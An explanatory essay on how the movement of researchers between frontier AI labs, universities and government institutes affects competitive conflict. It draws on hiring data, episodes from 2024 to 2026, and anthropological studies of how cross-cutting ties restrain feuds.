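# How the movement of people between AI labs, universities and governments affects competitive conflict

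## What kinds of movement and what kinds of conflict are meant?

Companies, universities and public bodies that work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) recruit from the same group of specialists, who often change employers. Personnel movement means any change or sharing of staff between organisations, including new jobs, temporary postings, joint appointments and board seats. How it affects rivalry between AI companies is an open question. A researcher who has worked at two organisations may trust people at both and pass on habits that make everyone's systems safer, but may also take secrets, recruit former colleagues and prompt a lawsuit.

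Most of the rivalry is between frontier labs, the companies that train AI systems at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities train the labs' staff and compete with them for senior researchers. Governments have become a third employer because they want to test what the labs build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, examines leading models before their release and would struggle to do so without people who have worked on such models. By AISI's own account, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the Prime Minister. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Why I joined AISI*, the chief scientist, Irving, describes working on AI for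 ten years, and leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, before his first job in government.

AISI chose these names for a page about its own strengths, so they show that some careers span all three kinds of employer, but not how many. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further, calling frontier AI development "deeply insular" and claiming that every leading organisation constantly absorbs newcomers and loses operational understanding. Part of its evidence is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years there, but the founders of one company are limited evidence for a claim about every lab.

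### Forms of movement

We can learn more about a move from whether the person keeps a stake in the old organisation, and whether anyone expects them to return, than from what the move is called. A stake, such as shares, a salary or a vote, gives the person something to lose if the old organisation suffers. A person who is expected to return has a reason to stay on good terms with both sides. If neither applies, only habit and affection connect the person to the old employer.

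People who simply take a new job usually don't plan to return, though they may keep some shares in their former employer. Southern reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) that Google lost two senior researchers to rivals within a week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In a group departure, several colleagues leave together. When a rival directly recruits a group or a single person, this is usually called poaching. When people leave to start their own company, the new company is called a spin-out. Anthropic is a spin-out founded by a group who left together.

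People who leave a company to found a rival can keep their shares in the old one. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. He told a court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the start-up. Three US senators call the recent deals de facto mergers in a letter to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and want regulators to block or reverse those that break antitrust law (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). Their examples include Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 for about $650 million, Google's with Windsurf in July 2025 for $2.4 billion, and the chip maker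 Nvidia's with Groq in December 2025 for $20 billion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more cautious, saying that his agency was beginning to examine whether companies use these deals to get around merger review (Reuters, *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

In its 2024 decision *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team. It also found that a team with its know-how may count as an enterprise under merger law even if no other assets come with it. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. When enough people move at once, the move starts to resemble the purchase of a company, and those who left may have little to return to at their old organisation.

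Other forms of movement leave a person attached to two institutions. One is a secondment, a temporary posting with a planned return. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Anthropic withheld some subjects, including the architecture of its models. The METR staff still work for METR and come to inspect, so this only partly resembles an ordinary secondment. Joint university posts divide a person's time in a more settled way. Xander Davies has a comparable arrangement, though as a student rather than a professor. He leads a team at UK AISI that tests the safeguards of frontier models by attacking them, and is also a doctoral student at Oxford, according to MATS's *Xander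 Davies*.

A person can join a board without changing jobs. A director who votes in one organisation may also own or run another, and then the position itself divides their loyalty. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competing lab, xAI. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers produced messages that appeared to show him trying to recruit its staff while he was still a director, as OPB reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Other messages appeared to show that Shivon Zilis, then a board member, kept him informed after he left. The lawyers chose these messages to damage Musk's credibility, so they are selective evidence.

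One person can move in several of these ways over a career. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Shazeer joined Google in 2000, left in 2021, founded the chatbot company Character.AI, came back through a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and left again less than two years later. Nobody had planned his return when he first left. A return can influence how a person behaves while away only if they expect it, or if everyone in their industry has learned that such returns happen.

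### From competition to conflict

Labs that try to outdo each other are not yet in conflict. The German sociologist Georg Simmel described competition as an indirect form of fighting, in which each side tries to win a prize held by a third party, usually a customer, by performing better. In his *Soziologie der Konkurrenz* (2008), the English translation of a 1903 essay, anyone who injures a competitor directly has stopped competing. Competition usually leaves society richer because both sides work on something that others want, provided that other kinds of conflict do not mix with it. Two labs that each try to release the cheaper or more useful model fit this description.

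Competitive conflict is rivalry that goes beyond trying to do better. An outsider can recognise it by conduct: lawsuits, raids on staff, public attacks, refusal to cooperate, or cuts to safety work to get ahead. Musk's lawsuit is a clear case. He sought $150 billion from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and the removal of OpenAI's chief executive and president, Reuters reported. Public criticism is harder to classify. In Simmel's example, a merchant who makes the public doubt a competitor's reliability is still competing, but by the definition used here, a lab that attacks another's honesty is in conflict with it. A single hire from a rival is ordinary business, and hiring counts as a raid only when it involves many people or there is evidence of intent to harm.

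Cutting safety work differs from the other items on the list because it need not involve any hostility. A lab that shortens its testing to release a model first does nothing to its rival. Any harm falls on users and the public, the third party whose favour both labs are seeking, so Simmel's case for competition fails here. Hostility and cutting safety work can also occur without each other, since labs on friendly terms might race recklessly and labs that are suing each other might both test with great care. Evidence that staff exchange reduces lawsuits would therefore not show whether it makes models safer.

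The list leaves out hostile feeling because outsiders cannot observe it reliably, though it may well help cause what they do observe. Psychologists use "rivalry" in a narrower sense than everyday speech. *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026) describes it as a relationship that raises the psychological stakes of a contest beyond what the prizes would explain, and that grows with similarity, repeated contests and close results. *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw) had earlier found such a pattern among American college basketball teams. Later research, which Grad and colleagues review, links rivalry to harder effort and also to more unethical behaviour. AI researchers who trained together and now release competing models seem likely candidates for this kind of rivalry, but that is an inference from research on athletes and programmers, and familiarity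 could as easily breed trust.

De-escalation means an observable fall in conflict, or a step by rivals to limit it. Expressions of goodwill alone do not count. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports some recent candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development and described steps his company had taken alone. OpenAI agreed to admit some form of embedded outside evaluators and suggested a shared measure of progress, based on how well its base models predict text. Admitting evaluators counts as a step, but an essay or a suggested measure counts only if somebody acts on it. None of this shows that personnel movement caused these developments.

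After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the remaining directors met Anthropic about a proposal to merge the companies and let Anthropic take over the leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in his testimony. This is an unusual case because a merger would have ended the rivalry by eliminating one of the competitors, whereas people who hope for less conflict usually expect both to remain.

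### Four channels, and what a tie requires

Movement could influence conflict through knowledge, safety practices, personal ties and divided loyalty. Each channel can work in either direction.

| Channel | How it could calm conflict | How it could sharpen conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Labs understand each other's work and have less reason to fear a surprise | The old lab sues or turns secretive; the new lab catches up and the race tightens |
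| Safety practices | Newcomers bring tests and precautions that become common to several labs | The old lab loses its most careful staff; newcomers bring a habit of haste |
| Personal ties | Former colleagues can check a rumour or settle a quarrel privately | Old grudges persist, and friends recruit friends away |
| Divided loyalty | A person with something to lose on both sides argues for restraint | Each side suspects a leak or a conflict of interest |

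This knowledge is mostly tacit, meaning skill that people have but have not written down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) treats hiring as a main way such knowledge moves between firms, based on earlier studies of inventors and engineers. Safety practices belong in a separate channel because a lab may know how to run a test and still decide not to.

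A single case can also involve more than one channel. In June 2025, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Warren and colleagues write that Google and many other Scale customers then cut ties with Scale because they now regarded it as part of a competitor. Divided loyalty seems to have led to a refusal to cooperate, but Meta had also bought 49 percent of Scale for more than $14 billion, and the customers might have left because of that purchase alone.

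It is tempting to count every move as a bridge between two labs. A cross-cutting tie is a relationship that links a member of one group to a member of a rival group, and a researcher who changes employer has, strictly, left one group and joined the other. For the move to create a tie, contact with former colleagues must survive it. For the tie to restrain a lab, the person must also have some influence over what the lab decides. An engineer who still has lunch with old friends but has no say over releases or lawsuits meets only the first condition, and a new head of research whose old colleagues no longer return calls meets only the second. (Whether ties that meet both conditions do restrain hostile groups is an old dispute in anthropology and political science.)

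Employers can also cut off their employees' outside contacts. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company cited its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute that account and said they had spent their last months there pressing for more collaboration on safety across the industry. Whoever is right, none of the three needed to change jobs to have a tie outside the company, and that tie gave them no power to preserve the contact. If OpenAI's lawyers read the messages correctly, Musk and Zilis had both contact and a vote on the board between them, but this did not prevent the lawsuit.

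### The selection effect

Even a clear difference between people who move and people who stay may not be caused by moving. Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, 20 of whom leave for a rival. A year later, someone asks all 100 whether competing labs should share their safety results. Fifteen of the 20 movers (75 percent) say yes, as do 24 of the 80 who stayed (30 percent). If they had all given the same answers before anyone left, then working at both labs did not make the movers more cooperative. Researchers who already thought well of the rival were more willing to work there.

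This is a selection effect, meaning that moving appears to have an effect because people who move already differed from those who stay. It can also run in the opposite direction if most of the people who leave have quarrelled with their managers. Selection can also occur among whole companies. Labs on good terms may more easily tolerate losing staff to each other, in which case good relations lead to the movement rather than result from it.

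Asking people before and after a move helps, but random assignment is better because something else may have changed their minds in between. Grad and colleagues studied 16,846 programmers on a contest platform that placed entrants in competition groups at random, so nobody could seek out or avoid old rivals. On average, programmers did better when they were placed among rivals, but less skilled programmers and those at risk of losing status did worse. AI researchers aren't assigned to labs at random, so the nearest substitute is an outside change that frees some people to move and not others, such as a new law on noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time after leaving.

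## How many people move between AI labs, and in which directions?

Outsiders count moves between labs mainly from public career profiles, which list people's employers and job dates. The companies that count them tend to publish ratios and percentages, so the direction of movement is clearer than its size. By 2025, far more engineers were leaving OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic than were going the other way. Over a few months that year, Meta hired many of the best-known researchers, and in 2026 OpenAI rehired some former employees.

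### Two counts of staff at the leading labs

The more recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British data vendor that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but left out managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, about twelve people joined DeepMind in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one.

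The older count comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which says its database, Beacon, covers more than 650 million professionals. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) summarises the results. The table shows SignalFire's retention rates beside Zeki's figures.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) |
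|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind has the lowest ratio of arrivals to departures but the second-highest retention. One reason is that the ratio depends on how fast a lab grows as well as on how many people leave. For example, two labs might each start a year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. The first would have to hire 1,620 people to grow by 152 percent, giving it a ratio of about 16 to 1. The second would have to hire only 370 to grow by 27 percent, giving it a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 to 2 may therefore reflect slower hiring, more departures or both.

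A second reason is that most of DeepMind's recent losses came after the period SignalFire measured. SignalFire's figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The same limit applies to Anthropic's 80 percent figure. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from its stock-market filing. At least 82 percent of those 5,300 employees had been there for less than two years, so the figure cannot cover them.

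Zeki also recorded where people went. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25 percent joined Anthropic, 21 percent Meta and 14 percent OpenAI. The other 40 percent went elsewhere. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that an unusually large number were starting their own companies and taking friends with them. (Some senior people have also gone to China, such as Wu Yonghui, who left DeepMind for ByteDance in February 2025, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*.)

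DeepMind may have gained specialists in large language models and related systems, even if their share of its staff fell. Zeki reports a net loss because these specialists made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners. But if two people join for each one who leaves, 100 leavers include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners include about 31.

In SignalFire's best-known result, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff, but it called the scale "striking". A difference in size alone can produce such a ratio. If a lab of 2,000 engineers and a lab of 200 each lose 2 percent of their staff to the other, 40 people move one way and 4 the other,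 a ratio of 10 to 1 even though neither lab is more attractive.

Zeki Data and SignalFire both have commercial reasons to publish striking numbers. Zeki Data (2025) describes its holdings as "the most accurate set of deep tech human capital intelligence data ever created", and it gave its 2026 analysis exclusively to Fortune, which makes the figures harder to check. SignalFire invests in technology companies and promotes Beacon through its reports. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they are losing people, while Zeki's figure for Anthropic is 22 to 1. The two may cover different jobs and periods, but with a gap this wide, the direction of the figures is safer to trust than their size.

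Public profiles have gaps that neither company can easily fill. Some people have no profile, or update it months late. DeepMind reportedly pays some departing researchers not to work for rivals for six to twelve months, and during that time a profile may still show the old job. A title such as "member of technical staff" is too vague to show much about someone's work. Zeki also leaves out executives and managers, so it misses many of the people whose moves make the news.

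Counts based on the news have the opposite bias. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), compiled from press reports, lists 41 direct moves between seven labs from January 2025 to 28 August 2026. Another version, Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), ends one day earlier and lists 51, including six from DeepMind to Anthropic. Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic. If only those six did, DeepMind lost just 24 in a year, which is implausibly few for a lab of its size. The press evidently reports only a small part of the movement.

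Moves between the closest rivals also make up a small part of their hiring. The Pragmatic Engineer ranked the employers that the labs recruit from most often. Google and Meta came first and second for both Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by companies such as Stripe, Microsoft and Apple. OpenAI wasn't among the six employers listed for Anthropic, and Anthropic wasn't among the ten listed for OpenAI.

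### The wider market up to 2022

Li and colleagues studied a much larger market in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They started with about 535 million employment records and searched each job title and description for 213 AI-related terms. They counted a move when someone's next job was at a different parent company, and dated it to the start of that job. They classed it as an AI move if the job the person had left matched one of the terms. They then added up these moves for each year to build a network showing how many people went from each company to each of the others.

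The 10 percent of companies that hired the most accounted for 55.8 percent of AI moves in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. The figure for other jobs stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring became more concentrated but remained less so than other hiring. Past hiring success helped companies more in AI, however. Li and colleagues' estimates imply that a company in the United States with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about 9 times as many for other jobs.

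The companies at the centre of the network changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which scores a company higher when it hires a larger share of the people leaving other high-scoring companies. They defined the core as the top tenth. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of companies in the AI core were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent of those in the core for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, 32.0 percent of the AI core remained.

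A rise of one standard deviation in a company's centrality score was also associated with a market value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and its assets. Li and colleagues point out that good prospects might attract both staff and investors, so the hiring may not have caused the increase. Still, the fact that a valuable position changes hands this often suggests that companies have a reason to fight over staff, though the study did not measure conflict.

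The data end in 2022, because records of moves become less complete after that year, so they miss nearly all of the hiring that followed ChatGPT. They also cover only companies listed on a stock exchange, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic in those years, and they count DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet. A move from DeepMind to Anthropic would therefore not appear. The ten most central American companies in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. The study describes the job market in which the frontier labs developed.

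### The main episodes from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, whole teams moved through licence-and-hire deals. Microsoft, Google and Amazon took the leading staff of Inflection, Character.AI and Adept respectively (The Indian Express, 2026). These people moved from small companies to very large ones, but not all of them stayed. Shazeer, who brought part of his Character.AI team back to Google, has since gone to OpenAI. Late in 2024, OpenAI hired three computer-vision researchers from DeepMind, including Lucas Beyer.

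In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. He wanted them for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Keenable's shorter list has thirteen researchers joining Meta in June 2025, including Beyer and the two others in OpenAI's Zurich office. Meta was the destination for 24 of the 41 moves on that list. On the longer list, the most common route was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14 moves. Whatever Meta intended, hiring so many people from one rival within a few weeks is enough to fit the definition of a raid.

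Meta reportedly offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases billions. Before Meta's recruiting campaign, OpenAI had already offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more to stop them joining Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said employees were staying anyway, which agrees with SignalFire's earlier figures, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

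Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left despite high pay, some of them for OpenAI. Researchers told Axios that they also cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. Someone who moves for these reasons may move again when another lab offers more of them.

New labs founded by former OpenAI staff then began to lose people to the large labs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had hired about 20 people from OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab before announcing the company in February 2025. It raised about $2 billion that July. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta late that year. In January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that two more co-founders,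 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, were returning to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Lia Guy, a researcher, was reportedly going there too.

The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who had hired him for OpenAI, said in a memo that Murati fired him after he told her he was considering leaving. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. If true, that would be evidence of intent to harm, but it is one unnamed person's guess. The same person thought money explained most of the departures.

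A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left Thinking Machines in July 2026, saying the role was harming her health. She reportedly also returned to OpenAI. By then several people had gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines and back. According to Keenable's longer list, which cites TechCrunch, Zoph moved on to DeepMind in August, and Metz moved to Meta.

DeepMind's heaviest losses came in the summer of 2026. John Jumper left for Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind. In August, DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control of the lab.

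Five current and former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures: large cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in rivals that were about to go public. Another former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab suddenly found themselves building products for Google. Tighter limits on publishing may also have contributed. None of them described a quarrel with a particular rival, so the moves seem to reflect dissatisfaction with their employer more than hostility between labs.

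In the autumn, Anthropic also lost three prominent people from the team behind Claude Code, its programming tool, within about ten days. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, had his last day on 23 October, and the engineer Thariq Shihipar announced his departure the next day. Cat Wu, the head of product, left on 30 October and joined OpenAI within days to manage its core products, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's Codex competes directly with Claude Code. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that Wu had also left Anthropic for the coding start-up Cursor in 2025 and soon returned.

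On 25 November, just after Anthropic's stock-market listing, Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 "失血"！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) repeated a claim that Shihipar had also gone to OpenAI. The claim came from an X account that tracks staff changes, and neither company had confirmed it. Anthropic is therefore known to have lost one senior manager to OpenAI that autumn, and may have lost one engineer, out of a workforce of 5,300.

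Most reported moves involving Elon Musk's xAI were departures. Anthropic had recruited an xAI co-founder by July (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). By October, xAI had merged with SpaceX. That month, OpenAI hired Graham Seamans, who had led xAI's sales team (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). OpenAI had also hired several people from SpaceX's computing team and from Cursor, which SpaceX had bought in August.

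Anthropic's listing changes what its staff stand to lose by leaving. Their outstanding share options were worth about $98 billion in June 2026, according to the company's filing. Nearly half of that value was in unvested options, which employees usually forfeit if they leave, so they have a strong reason to stay. Under the terms in the filing, some current and former employees can sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35 percent after the annual results. A former employee who works for a rival may therefore still own part of Anthropic. Wu said the chance to sell her shares sooner played no part in her decision.

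### One-way and two-way flows

The direction of movement affects which labs have ties to each other, even when the number of moves is the same. In a hypothetical example, 60 researchers change jobs among three labs, A, B and C, and each stays in touch with five people at the old lab. If A and B each lose 30 researchers to C, the moves create 150 ties between A and C and 150 between B and C, but none between A and B. If ten researchers move in each of the six possible directions, the moves create 100 ties between each pair of labs.

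| | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between A and C | 150 | 100 |
| Contacts between B and C | 150 | 100 |
| Contacts between A and B | 0 | 100 |
| Newcomers who know another lab from the inside | 60 at C, none at A or B | 20 at each lab |
| Net loss of staff | 30 each at A and B | none |

There are 300 contacts in both cases. But with one-way movement, nobody at A or B has worked at the other, so the two labs have no contacts with each other if they quarrel. Their former employees may become friends at C, but those friendships are inside one company and don't link rivals. A and B also have a reason to resent C, because they lost employees in the same moves that created their contacts with it.

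SignalFire's ratio is close to the one-way case, with about 8 engineers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for every 1 who moved the other way. Anthropic therefore gained many more people with inside knowledge of its rival than OpenAI did. Wu brought such knowledge to a senior post at OpenAI, which may matter more than several junior hires if she has a say in how OpenAI treats Anthropic. Meta's campaign began as a one-way flow and became slightly more balanced when some recruits returned to OpenAI.

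The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each person who moves keeps five contacts at their old lab. Zeki and SignalFire record jobs, not friendships. The true number probably varies a great deal with how people leave. Jumper's colleagues followed him to Anthropic within weeks, which suggests close ties but also left him with fewer contacts at DeepMind. Zoph may have kept far fewer than five, since his old and new employers publicly disagreed about why he left.

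## When do ties between hostile groups restrain conflict?

Contacts between rival labs matter here only if they can restrain conflict. Anthropologists studied whether ties between groups had this effect among people who had no police or courts to stop a feud. They argued that a group finds it hard to attack another when some of its own members have relatives or duties on the other side. Researchers have since tested versions of this idea on Amazonian societies, Indian cities and European royal families, with mixed results.

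### The argument from feuds

Simmel also wrote about people who belong to several groups at once. When a person's relatives, neighbours and workmates are different people, an opponent in a quarrel about land may be an ally in a quarrel about a marriage, which makes it hard to treat anyone purely as an enemy.

In *Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society*, Colson (1953) studied the problem among the Tonga of what is now Zambia, who traditionally had no ruler with the power to punish a killing. Members of a Tonga clan lived scattered among many villages, so next-door neighbours could be on opposite sides of a dispute between clans and had good reason to want it settled.

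Gluckman (1955), in *The Peace in the Feud*, developed the argument from Edward Evans-Pritchard's research on the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. Each year the Nuer moved to high ground during the floods and back to the remaining water during the drought, so they often had to take their herds across other groups' land. A tribe could have more than 60,000 members. It had rules about what a wronged person was owed, but no official could summon an offender or enforce a judgement.

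When a Nuer man kills someone from a nearby village, the dead man's relatives in the male line must either kill him or one of his male-line relatives, or accept cattle as compensation. The Nuer consider the killer polluted, and he may not eat or drink until a ritual expert, called a man of the earth, has let blood from his body. If he lives close to his victim's family, he stays at the expert's sanctuary, where he is safe from them. This gives everyone else time to think about what they would lose in a feud.

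Some of the dead man's relatives live in the killer's village, where their neighbours expect them to fight on the killer's side. Some of the killer's relatives live among the avengers and could be killed in revenge. Gluckman thought this danger would lead the killer's family to offer payment, though he admitted that Evans-Pritchard had not reported it.

Marriage creates more people with divided interests. A Nuer man may not marry within his clan or marry any relative he can trace within six generations, so the men of each group find wives in many other groups. If he fights his wife's family, she can make his home life unpleasant. Her brother can also curse the couple's sons, and the Nuer believe this can ruin the sons' cattle and crops. After a killing, the man of the earth goes between the two families and tries to persuade the dead man's relatives to accept cattle as compensation. He can't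 give orders, so he depends on the people on each side who already want the feud to end.

Gluckman expected this to work only among people who needed one another. Groups at opposite ends of a tribe shared no water or pasture, so a feud between them could continue without anyone paying compensation. The rules of fighting also changed with distance. Men of the same village fought with clubs and men of different villages with spears, and the Nuer took captives and destroyed grain stores only when they raided foreigners. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Gluckman's book *Custom and Conflict in Africa* turned "divide and rule" into "divide and cohere". He explained how a feud could end but did not count how many ended this way.

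### How many ties are enough?

A few ties between groups may make no difference. In an invented example, a village council has ten members and needs six votes to retaliate against another village for a killing. Members with kin in the other village always vote against retaliating, and the rest always vote for it. If four members have kin there, the other six have enough votes and the raid goes ahead. If a fifth member has kin there, only five votes remain and there is no raid.

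Most people's loyalties are less reliable than this. The last column of the table assumes that each member with kin on the other side is as likely to vote for retaliation as against it.

| Members with kin on the other side | Chance of stopping the raid if they all vote against | Chance if each has an even chance of voting against |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 3% |
| 6 | 100% | 11% |
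| 8 | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 100% | 62% |

With five such members, all five must vote against, and the chance of that is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. Five strong ties therefore do more than ten weak ones. Ties outside the council count only if the people who have them can pressure its members, as a Nuer wife could pressure her husband. Each village has its own council, and a vote for peace in one does not stop the other from attacking.

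The five members without kin may also decide that the other five are disloyal and exclude them. If a majority of those present can then order the raid, it passes by five votes to none. Kruger (2019), in *Replicating and Extending Evidence for the Unilaterality of Group Loyalty*, argues that people see anyone with loyalties to competing groups as a likely defector, and so expect loyalty to only one side. Four earlier studies supported this, but critics blamed design flaws for some of the results, and some participants found the material confusing. If the argument is right, hostility between groups makes people distrust the members who could help to end it.

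### Peace at home and war abroad

In the 1950s the anthropologist Robert Murphy described how ties among the Mundurucú of the Brazilian Amazon kept the peace within the group while they fought other peoples. Mundurucú men moved into their wives' households when they married, so men from different clans had to live together. *War and the sexes in Amazonia* (2019) explains that Murphy, drawing on Simmel, argued that this arrangement forced the men to suppress their quarrels and helped them to cooperate. The Mundurucú were also feared for their long-distance raids, and men who have learned to cooperate across clans can form a larger war party.

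Where sons stay with their fathers after marriage, brothers and male cousins live near each other all their lives and can quickly gather to avenge an insult. Anthropologists call these groups of men fraternal interest groups, and societies organised this way tend to have more feuding. Where men move away to marry, those who would have fought together live in different places and have to consider their new neighbours before joining a feud.

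Marriage between groups can also help them make war. Among the Yanomamö, another Amazonian people, men who raided together often came from different villages and were related by marriage. The tie allied two villages against a third. *Blood of the Leviathan* argues that anthropologists have wrongly treated wars among such peoples as purely their own creation and neglected the effects of Western contact, so these cases may be weaker evidence about custom than they seem.

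In 1979, Kang tested across cultures whether groups that marry each other are generally more peaceful. In a later comparison of a standard sample of the world's societies, intermarriage did not help predict which societies had peace between their own communities. Trade came close to having a detectable effect. There was stronger evidence that peace was related to where couples lived after marriage and whether communities defended each other against outsiders. Intermarriage alone therefore seems a poor guide to peace, perhaps because many marriages link people who have no say in whether to fight.

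### Neighbours and business partners in Indian cities

Varshney (2001), in *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society*, asked why Hindus and Muslims riot in some Indian cities but rarely or never in others. He and Steven Wilkinson used newspaper reports to record the riots from 1950 to 1995. Eight cities with about 5 percent of India's population accounted for nearly 46 percent of the deaths. Varshney matched three of these cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims. His team interviewed about 700 residents and nearly 125 politicians, officials and other leading figures.

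He describes one pair in detail. Aligarh, in the north, is among the eight violent cities, while Calicut, in the south, had no riot in the twentieth century. Both are 36 to 38 percent Muslim. Between 1989 and 1992, a Hindu nationalist campaign to destroy a mosque in Ayodhya led to violence in much of India, and false rumours spread in both cities. In Calicut, the press and committees of Hindus and Muslims helped officials disprove them. Newspapers in Aligarh printed false reports that Muslim hospital staff were murdering Hindu patients, and nearly 70 people died in the riots.

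Everyday contact was more common in Calicut than in Aligarh. About 83 percent of people interviewed in Calicut said Hindus and Muslims often ate together, compared with 54 percent in Aligarh. About 90 percent said their children played together, compared with 42 percent in Aligarh.

But Varshney gives more weight to shared organisations than to friendship. Elderly residents of Aligarh remembered neighbourhoods being much more mixed in the 1930s and 1940s. When politicians began to use thugs to spread violence, people moved to streets where their own religion was in the majority, despite good relations with their neighbours.

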